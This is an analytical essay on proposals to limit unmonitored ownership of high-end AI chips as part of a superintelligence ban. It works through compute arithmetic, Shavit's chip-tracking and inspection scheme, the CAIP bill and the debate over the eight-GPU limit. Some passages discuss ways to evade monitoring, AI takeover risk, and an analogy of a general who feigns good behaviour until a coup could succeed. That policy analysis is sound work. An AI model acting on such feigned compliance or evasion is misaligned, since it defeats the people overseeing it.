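# Limits on How Many High-End AI Chips a Person May Own in Proposals to Ban Superintelligence

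## Why a ban on superintelligence would limit private chip ownership

Several proposals to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, would make it illegal to hold more than a small number of high-end AI chips without letting an authority monitor them. The best-known advocates of this rule work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set the limit at eight chips in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by MIRI's technical governance team that November, drafts a treaty for the United States, China and any other willing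 country, with a limit of 16 chips.

No country has adopted the rule, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same draft, responds that many policies lack support until a crisis or a surge of public feeling. That is true of some policies, but it gives no reason to expect the same for this one.

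### The chips and the units

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for computer games, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for millions of points on a screen. Training an AI model also consists mostly of simple calculations repeated on an enormous scale, so AI developers began using GPUs too.

The H100, a data center chip that the American company Nvidia announced in 2022, is called a graphics processing unit (GPU), but only two of the 66 processing clusters on its main version can handle graphics (NVIDIA, 2022). That version has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia offers it in servers of four or eight chips. One H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025. Faster chips have since come out, but the proposals still use the H100 as their standard of comparison.

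The argument uses two units that are easy to confuse. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the number of FLOP measures how much calculation a job takes in total. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip calculates. An H100 can perform at most about 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's internal numbers. Training a leading model takes so much computation that developers spread it over thousands of chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Google trained one system on 800 GPUs in 2016, and that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).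 A single H100 running at half its top speed would need about 32,000 years to do that many.

Memory is another reason large models need so many chips. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion internal numbers, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Storing them takes more than ten H100s before any training starts.

### From a cap on training to a cap on holdings

Scher and colleagues would prefer to ban only dangerous models, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore propose limiting the amount of computation used in training, which is fairly easy to define and measure and has risen along with the abilities of AI models. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and supervision, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing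 models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of this general kind.

A threshold on training is hard to enforce directly because an official looking at a room full of working chips cannot tell whether they have just begun a small lawful run or are months into an unlawful one. The chips are easier to control because they are expensive physical objects with a narrow supply chain. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The plan is therefore to control training mainly by controlling hardware.

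A simple formula links the hardware to the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilization for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues list the formula as one of two ways to estimate how much calculation went into a model. The other is to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data.

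Epoch AI applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI, its developer, reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100 chip, which could be 2,500 chips for one day or 25 chips for 100 days. The V100 has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization and 86,400 seconds per day, the total is 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, a run of that size would fall just below the threshold for supervision.

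Solving the same formula for time converts a cap on training into a cap on the number of chips a person may own. Ten H100s running at half their top speed perform a combined 5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so they would need 2×10⁸ seconds, a little over six years, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The other entries below are calculated the same way.

| H100s at half speed | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
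|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | half an hour | 2 days |

These times are rounded and assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would halve every entry, and lower utilization would lengthen them. Neither correction changes the pattern. A person with ten chips can cross the lower threshold within a month but needs years to reach the upper one, while a person with a thousand chips can reach the upper one in weeks. An authority that knows a person owns only a few chips therefore doesn't need to know how they are used. Scher and colleagues write that limiting unmonitored computing speed makes an illegally large run "infeasibly slow".

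A delay of years would still leave training possible, and how much protection it gives is debatable. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, partly because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and overtake one who started earlier. But MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better chips and methods. If that worked, a developer would gain much less by waiting, and a patient rule-breaker would have more reason to begin at once. The rule-breaker would still have to keep an unlawful project powered, in repair and secret for six years, which seems a real obstacle, though one harder to quantify than the training time.

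The arithmetic also holds only if each owner's chips are used separately. If a hundred people with ten H100s each could pool their chips without losing efficiency, the combined thousand would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues treat chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, regardless of location, and would restrict research into methods for spreading a training run across many sites.

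The same chips can train a model, run a finished one or simulate the weather, and their owner can switch between these tasks in software. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring any set of chips above the limit that somebody could configure to train or run AI. The rule would apply even to an owner who has never trained a model and has no wish to.

### One measure for different chips

A limit on H100s alone would be worthless, since buyers could turn to some other chip. The draft therefore counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, which Scher and colleagues set at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. For TPP they give this formula:

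TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

The measure comes from American export controls. An October 2023 rule in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, explains its parts. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the basic step of AI calculation. The measure includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies.

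"Non-sparse" rules out a flattering way of counting. The H100 can skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model, and this doubles its nominal speed. The 16-bit speed on the specification sheet from NVIDIA, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, includes the doubling. Half of it is about 990 trillion. Since each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, that is 495 trillion steps per second, or 495 MacTOPS. The calculation for one H100 is then:

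2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

The H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is practically the same. If a chip's TPP varies by number format, the export rule uses the highest value.

The Federal Register rule required a license to export chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to listed countries, including China. One H100 has more than three times that TPP. The rule did not limit what Americans could own at home. MIRI's draft takes the TPP metric from export law but applies it to the total held by one owner or in one place.

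TPP measures only arithmetic performance and ignores memory, although a chip with little memory is much less useful for training a large model. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but judge it less important than speed. Officials enforcing a treaty can easily apply a single number from a data sheet to thousands of products, but relying on it will make some chips seem more dangerous than they are. This matters most for consumer cards, the GPUs sold to the public for games and home computers. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

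The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the industry's scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 each of five leading developers used between about 615,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with OpenAI using the most. The limit is roughly a hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's figure. Almost any limit would bring the big developers under monitoring, so the exact number matters mainly to small companies, university groups and the occasional private person. MIRI likens 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

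### Four different duties

Discussions of "banning GPUs" tend to conflate an outright ban on owning chips with requirements to register them, accept monitoring, or move them into an approved building. These measures burden owners very differently, and a proposal can include one without the others.

A ban on ownership makes possession itself an offense, no matter what the owner is willing to disclose. MIRI's draft applies such a ban only to countries outside the agreement and people in them, who could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would also let the governing council order a country that had broken the treaty to give up AI hardware as a penalty.

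Registration means telling an authority what chips one has and where, and does not by itself restrict their use. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to list every covered chip cluster, their term for a set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. The list would include each cluster's location, chip types and quantities, and serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Smaller holdings would not be listed. Scher and colleagues considered registering every H100-class chip outside these clusters and every sale, but left this out, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are listed.

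Monitoring goes further by checking what the chips do. Inspectors could be on site, install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. The owner could keep using the chips for permitted purposes, but they would have to stay switched off if the inspectors could not confirm that the use was lawful.

The requirement to move chips would fall mainly on owners of modest clusters. A large data center could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors inside, but a cluster of a few dozen chips might have to go to a bigger facility, where its owner would use it over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, since customers of cloud companies already work that way. The comparison is fair for daily use but weaker for control. The owner has paid for the chips, yet the international body would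 have to approve any transfer, with 14 days' notice, and nobody could scrap even a broken chip without oversight.

Most of the proposals limit how many chips a person may hold without monitoring, rather than how many a person may own. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a billionaire could own 10,000 H100s in a declared and inspected facility, but a hobbyist with 17 in a basement would exceed the limit. The hobbyist could not avoid this by keeping nine chips at home and eight at a friend's house, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to get under the limit. The treaty would bind governments, which would then have to pass laws binding their citizens, and any penalties for the hobbyist would depend on those laws. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 statute by which the US Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

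## Drafts of 2023 and 2024 that would register or license hardware

MIRI's 2025 proposals built on the older idea that governments should track, inspect or license AI hardware. At least four proposals published between March 2023 and April 2024 called for this, but none became law. They differ on how small a holding has to be before the authorities can ignore it.

### Tracking every chip sold

The least detailed of the four is Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He was replying to a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, which he thought was far too little. Yudkowsky wanted to close all large GPU clusters, end all large training runs and limit the computing power anyone may use in training, with no exception for governments or militaries. The limit would be lowered over the years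 as training methods improved. The article's only sentence on chip sales is "Track all GPUs sold."

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence covers the graphics card in a gaming computer as well as a rack of H100s. It leaves open who would keep the record and whether a buyer would have to do anything. Manufacturers and shops could do all the tracking, with owners hardly noticing, or owners might have to report every resale and house move.

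No government adopted the idea. Even MIRI's 2025 agreement leaves out a register of chip sales. Congress has seen a much narrower version. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the think tank CSIS, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Chip Security Act in May 2025 that would require high-performance AI chips to carry security mechanisms before export. One possible mechanism is a periodic check-in with a server to confirm the chip's location. A U.S. House draft of the *Chip Security Act* would have the Secretary of Commerce issue the standards. The requirement is meant to stop smuggling and applies to exports, so it would not create a register of the chips Americans own at home.

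### A chip directory and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, describes in much more detail what tracking might involve. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022, and the question in the title is how a government could be confident that nobody had secretly trained a model of that size or larger against agreed rules. Shavit did not specify the rules, which might limit total computation, forbid certain training data or set a maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. His scheme would check compliance in three places.

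In the first check, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the part of the AI model then in memory. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in a harmless model first. The owner would keep the copy. The chip, or a server that the inspectors trust, would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that practically no other data would produce. An inspector could later ask for the copy and use the hash to confirm that it had not been changed.

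One chip's copy is a string of numbers that means nothing on its own, so the data center has to supply the rest. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training and check whether they got roughly the same numbers. They would do this on an isolated set of chips that both sides trusted, so that the owner's data and model did not leak.

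Supply-chain monitoring would stop an owner from hiding chips. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make suitable chips, few enough to watch. An international group of governments would follow each chip from the factory to its final owner and enter its serial number in a directory. Owners would have to update their entries when they resold a chip or one broke.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips in the directory, and probability theory gives the size of the sample. Let q be the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives an illegal run away:

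q = share of the owner's chips used in the run × chance that such a chip saved at least one copy

If inspectors sample s chips, the chance that every one of them misses the run is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, they need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for an illegal training run of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days. At full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. If each chip saves a copy of the model's weights every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one during the month. About 3.6 percent of the company's chips would then hold a copy from the illegal run, so inspectors who want a 90 percent chance of catching it must check a little over 60 chips a month. Shavit puts the yearly total at 771, which is a light burden for a company of that size.

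Smaller runs are much harder to find. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's 2025 agreement, would use a tenth as many chips over the same period, so catching it would take roughly ten times as many inspectors. Random sampling is therefore better for enforcing a limit on only the very largest runs than for enforcing a low ceiling.

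The scheme also depended on a reliable way to prove that a training record was genuine, and Shavit pointed out that nobody knew one. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the rerunning test. Firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt until somebody solved that problem. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, to buyers whom governments might not be able to trace.

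Shavit deliberately left out consumer devices, partly because large-scale training on gaming cards was possible but slow and expensive. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data, and an H100 can do this at 900 gigabytes per second, against 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Shavit also objected that enforcing rules on small-scale training would mean policing what people do on their own computers, calling this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit would consider exempting individuals who buy data-center chips, as long as they account for a small fraction of the total. MIRI's later agreement has no such exemption for individuals above its limit.

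The exemption leaves two risks, because small models can do serious harm and anyone who obtained an illegally trained large model could run it on gaming cards. Shavit accepted both risks and argued for stopping the most dangerous models before they exist. The exemption also depends on gaming cards staying bad at training a model together. If that changed, Shavit suggested searching for data centers directly, regulating the high-capacity switches that could connect many cards, or fitting consumer chips with a processor that monitors them, though Shavit's own moral objection would apply to the last option.

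Researchers have taken up this work more than governments have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports growing interest among policymakers but calls for more research before anyone can build a reliable system. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware mechanisms, software audit trails and whistleblower protection among the ways to check what AI developers do.

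### Reporting large concentrations

Also in 2023, two advocates of limits on AI computation drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. Countries that joined would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹. Both thresholds were low even then. By Shavit's figures, Google's 2022 language model PaLM had used 2.56×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had used about 300 times the Danger Threshold.

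The lower number matters for hardware because the treaty defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above the Danger Threshold. One H100 at half its top speed performs 10²¹ operations in about 23 days. If most consumer hardware has a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity, as MIRI estimates, a gaming computer would need two to eight months. The real times would be longer, because the treaty counts 32-bit operations, which are slower than the 16-bit ones assumed here. The definition sets no time limit, so, read literally, it covers a great many ordinary gaming computers, although a lenient government could interpret "powerful" to exclude some of them.

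The duty attached to this hardware is much narrower than the definition. Governments would report to international authorities how much advanced hardware they have in "large concentrations" and where it is. They would also have to accept checks on the declared sites and a procedure that could uncover secret ones. The treaty places no direct duty on private owners. But a government can't report clusters it doesn't know about, so it would probably have to pass a law requiring their owners to come forward. Someone with a single card would have no obligations unless their own country went further, which the treaty allows.

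The treaty does not specify how many chips count as a large concentration. A university with 40 H100s could not tell from the text whether it had to declare them, and two governments could in good faith give different answers. MIRI's 2025 agreement sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

No country adopted the treaty, which was offered as a template for others to improve. It called for talks on an international agency to enforce the cap and adjust both thresholds.

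### Permits for a set of machines

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, wrote for Congress instead. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* describes the group's aim as giving the US government a "stop button for AI" that would include hardware monitoring. CAIP posted a full bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in March 2024 and launched it publicly that April. CAIP's *Release* (2024) describes the bill as a framework of permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability and emergency powers, all under a new federal agency.

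The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorts AI systems by how much concern they raise. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially count as low-concern, and its developer would have no obligations to the agency. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to register their training plans in advance, including the location and maximum computation, and test the systems every month. High-concern systems are those that have a capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. They would require separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the finished model and release to users.

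The hardware permit covers a specific collection of machines, and the owner would have to apply again to expand or substantially change it. The agency would judge the application on the owner's plans for checking who the customers are, keeping hackers out and preventing physical theft. Panels of three judges would normally decide within 60 days, and applicants could appeal. These criteria suit a company that rents out computing power but make little sense for a private person with a few chips, who has no customers to check. Such a person would also be unlikely to train a high-concern system, since a few chips need years to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP.

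A separate section of the bill provides for tracking "high performance" AI hardware, whether or not its owner holds a permit. Mowshowitz wanted it to be more specific about which hardware counts. CAIP's model legislation does define a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster", but the head of the agency could change both definitions by regulation. The rules might therefore be extended to owners they didn't originally cover without a vote in Congress.

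As Mowshowitz describes the criminal penalties, anyone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions, or knowingly lied in an application could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without asking for a permit would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in prison. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore do better not to apply, an incentive Mowshowitz disliked.

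The emergency powers might have posed a greater risk to chip owners. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress, and the government could then limit access to hardware or halt AI work. Ignoring an emergency order would be a felony. Even an owner who had followed every rule could lose the use of expensive machines for a year. Mowshowitz defended the powers, arguing that a president would need some lawful way to stop a real AI emergency.

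Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional". Mowshowitz supported monitoring hardware but thought the 10²⁴ threshold too low. Jules Robins welcomed the bill but worried that a developer might train a frontier model without gathering a stock of specialized chips. Mowshowitz conceded that this would undermine the approach, but expected such training to remain very inefficient for some time.

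The bill had no sponsor at its launch, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a LessWrong post on the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act. This version, presented in the center's *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the hardware monitoring but based permits on independent private audits. It was still only a model that congressional offices could borrow from. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which was introduced in Congress that December, would have created an office to review AI models for national security risks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct.

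Lawyers and campaigners continued to discuss licensing outside Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) examined how much oversight the US government could carry out under existing law. The first power on its list was to "track and license hardware".

### Chip, cluster or training run

| Proposal | Where the hardware duty starts | Who would carry it |
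|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | A single GPU, when somebody sells it | Not stated |
| Shavit's scheme | A single data-center chip, with a possible exemption for individuals | Chip owners, mostly data-center operators |
| Compute cap treaty | A "large concentration" of chips | Governments |
| CAIP's bill (permit) | A particular collection of machines for a high-concern system | The permit applicant |

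Under Shavit's proposal, the duty to register starts at one chip, but owners break the underlying rule only if they carry out a forbidden training run. A company could lawfully own a million chips as long as they were all in the directory and inspectors found no violations. CAIP's bill also ties its permits to the kind of AI system involved, so the same machines might need a permit for one project but not for another.

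Applying the rules from the first chip helps enforcement. A register of sales would reveal someone who buys a thousand chips from fifty dealers, whereas under a cluster rule the authorities have to discover the finished cluster. The drawback is that the register also records every harmless buyer, including, under Yudkowsky's wording, everyone who buys a gaming card. Shavit's directory mostly avoids this by listing only data-center chips, which few private people buy.

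Most later proposals would regulate chips only when they are grouped into clusters. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, the campaign group Future of Life Institute asked for a registry of "chip aggregations", with stricter checks to follow. MIRI's 2025 agreement also applies to clusters. This approach exempts people who own one or two chips, but it works only if the rule defines how many chips make a cluster.

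## The eight-GPU limit in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs into places where observers from several countries can monitor it. Small holdings could stay outside these places. They call a low threshold the "safest bet", "say, at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024", in a passage reproduced in fil-ter's notes on the book. It would be illegal to keep nine in a garage without the international authority's monitoring.

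*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives eight as an example of a low limit, not as the result of a calculation. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, also hedges the number, giving the limit as "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". The annotated treaty on the same website describes the book's figure as a "clearly-safe limit", doubles it to 16, and says all such numbers should be treated as guesses.

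Eight H100s fill one of Nvidia's larger standard servers, so the rule would let a person keep one full server. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, eight H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10²² FLOP, about four years to perform 10²⁴, and about 2,000 years to match the training run for Grok 4.

### The argument from unequal errors

The argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a superintelligence, or how close today's systems are. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares the problem to human evolution. Our ancestors' brains gradually grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same anatomy, and this was enough to create a huge gap in ability. Since scientists can't say what made the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are "flying blind" and wouldn't recognize a similar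 threshold as they approached it.

Yudkowsky and Soares then compare the consequences of setting the limit too low and too high. If governments set it too low, a few people make less progress on interesting projects. They expect this to affect few people because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. If governments set it too high, "everyone dies". Because the second mistake is so much worse, they see no point in working out exactly how large a data center can safely be, and they think governments should choose a number well below any level that could plausibly be dangerous.

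Yudkowsky and Soares also want a low limit because algorithms are improving. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they estimate that training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips, over 12,000 times the proposed limit. More efficient methods would shrink that margin. Even if governments banned new models, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works and invent methods that need fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban such research as well.

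The comparison of errors assumes that nobody could correct a limit that was too high in time. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in Asterisk, Clara Collier doubts the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, and argues that people will have more than one if AI improves gradually. In that case, governments that had allowed 1,000 unmonitored chips might lower the limit after seeing somebody build a dangerous but containable system.

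Rob Bensinger's defense of the book, *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with help from MIRI staff, gives a counterexample in which a ruler tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but the general's good behavior while a coup would fail is little evidence of what the general will do once one could succeed. Gradual progress helps only if problems become visible while people can still deal with them, and neither side can show whether they will. Collier's objection is also weaker for hidden chips than for the big developers, because fewer people could notice a warning.

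### What keeps the limit above zero

Taken alone, the argument supports a limit of zero, because if any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any inconvenience, even one chip is too many. Ordinary processors can also do the arithmetic of AI, so a strict limit of zero would cover phones and laptops. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want that, so they must have other reasons for not setting the limit lower.

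Very small clusters may add almost no danger. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the website's commentary on the draft treaty, says that small-scale training probably poses minimal risk. This can be a reasonable judgment even if no one knows how large a cluster has to be before it becomes dangerous. But it is based on present AI methods, and better algorithms could make it wrong.

The harm from lost uses grows as the limit falls. Cutting it from 16 chips to eight would affect some laboratories and a few rich hobbyists. Cutting it to a fraction of one H100 would affect far more people because it would cover gaming computers. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* that most people "wouldn't even notice the difference" if AI research stopped. That is believable if the limit is eight data-center chips, but a limit near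 zero would make it plainly false.

The book's eight-GPU limit would be hard to enforce. According to the Article V commentary, authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. According to the commentary, even a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce. A limit of eight would be harder still, although the threat of punishment might deter some people whom inspectors would never find. If it didn't, the rule would mainly restrain owners who obey the law, and they are the least likely to be running a secret project.

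There is also a political reason to let people keep their gaming computers. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares urge supporters not to tie a ban on superintelligence to disputes over AI art or drone warfare, since a ban needs support from people who disagree about those things. They don't apply this point to chip limits, but it is relevant there too, because a rule that took away gaming computers would turn many people against a ban they might otherwise accept.

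These considerations rule out zero, and the argument from unequal errors rules out 10,000. Neither picks out eight over 16, or even over 50.

### Readers who put the danger lower

The book's title is meant literally. According to *Book Review*, a largely favorable review on LessWrong, the book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything close to current techniques and under anything like present conditions. Even that reviewer would add "probably". The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

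A made-up example helps to show how much this matters. Suppose a worldwide ban is already working, and raising the private limit from eight chips to 100 adds a one-in-a-million chance that somebody secretly builds a superintelligence. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is:

expected deaths = 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 × chance that superintelligence kills everyone

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Expected deaths from the higher limit |
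|---|---|
| 95% | 7,600 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 8 |

At 5 percent, 400 expected deaths still seems too many to accept so that a few people can keep bigger private clusters. The case for a low limit therefore holds even if the estimated danger is much lower, provided the ban is already in place. But it depends just as much on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the true figure were one in a billion, the expected deaths would fall from 400 to 0.4. Multiplying an enormous loss by an invented probability can justify almost any limit, so the result is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it seem.

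A lower estimate of the risk does more to weaken the case for the ban itself. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would have to count the good it might do in the other 95 percent of cases as a loss from the ban, and that loss is much larger than the hobbyist's lost projects. Without a ban, the private limit achieves little, because the big companies would go on building with hundreds of thousands of chips each.

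Bensinger argues that even a 10 percent risk should be enough to make people stop, since nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill answered that a person could consistently believe both that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but said he knew of nobody who did. He prefers many smaller technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI down when it begins to improve itself quickly. For now he leans toward thinking faster progress is mildly good, partly because society would recognize the problem earlier. The two men therefore disagree about whether anything short of a ban would work, as well as about the size of the risk.

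Collier sees the chip rule as the conclusion of a very specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. Collier says more mainstream AI safety organizations think governments could not carry out such policies, and that the policies would wreck the world economy if they did. The economic objection applies much more to shutting down large AI developers than to the private limit, since few businesses depend on someone keeping nine H100s without inspectors' oversight.

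### The dispute over MacAskill's review

MacAskill reviewed the book on X. His paragraph on policy quoted the authors' demand that governments everywhere make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, but did not mention any specific number of GPUs. He thought such a ban was extremely unlikely to happen and could be harmful if governments did it badly, since stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up. He also thought the demand distracted from more concrete work. Bensinger took the paragraph as a rejection of almost any government restriction on the race to superintelligence, including chip monitoring.

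Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, introduced the figure of eight into the argument in a comment there on Bensinger's reply. He thought Bensinger had read one paragraph too literally, and suggested that MacAskill had meant to object to an immediate worldwide ban using "relatively crude tools like banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". Another commenter called this phrase a straw man, writing that the book gives eight as a possible threshold at which international monitoring begins. But Habryka was guessing at MacAskill's view of the proposal, and himself complained that the review mischaracterized the book's policies.

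The phrase misdescribes the proposal because it leaves out that the chips are the most advanced of 2024, that the number is an example, and that the limit applies only to unmonitored chips. But adding these details makes the rule sound milder than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to keep nine such chips in a garage unmonitored, rather than just start monitoring the owner. This comes close to a ban on having that many chips for a private person who wants to keep them at home and can't arrange inspections.

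MacAskill later replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him, in ways that Habryka and two others had pointed out. He said he "definitely" did not think government monitoring of computing power was a bad idea, because he likes society to have more options. Bensinger had similarly defended monitoring by arguing that even people who doubt the world will ever need to halt AI should want to keep a halt possible, in case they learn something that changes their minds. The two are therefore much closer on tracking chips than on using that knowledge to stop development now. Someone could support monitoring and still oppose a criminal penalty for owning a ninth H100.

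### Gaming cards and ordinary computers

The commenter who objected to the phrase "more than 8 GPUs" also worried that it would make people think of consumer hardware. A gamer may well own a GPU, and an office could have eight. Hardly anyone has an H100 at home, because it costs about as much as a car and needs data-center power and cooling.

To show the difference, the commenter quoted a passage from the book's online text, in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, that describes AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than "standard computers (consumer CPUs)". A CPU (central processing unit) is a computer's general-purpose processor. Another participant objected that this was the wrong comparison, because people would run into the prohibition first with consumer GPUs, and an H100 is not thousands of times better than those.

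A contributor who helped write the passage defended it but agreed that a comparison with consumer GPUs might make more sense. The contributor was mainly concerned about how much the treaty would burden the public. The contributor thought that having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but that banning ordinary laptops would be very burdensome or impossible, so it was reasonable to compare an H100 with both. The contributor guessed that an H100 is between three and 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good study to cite. The contributor thought an H100 was probably less than ten times better than top consumer GPUs.

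Comparing an H100 with a CPU is a poor way to measure even the limit's effect on laptops, because most of a laptop's capacity for this kind of calculation is in its graphics processor. Memory is a clearer difference between the H100 and gaming cards. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Nvidia's RTX 5080 and 32 for the RTX 5090. It also moves data in and out of memory faster and is much quicker at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

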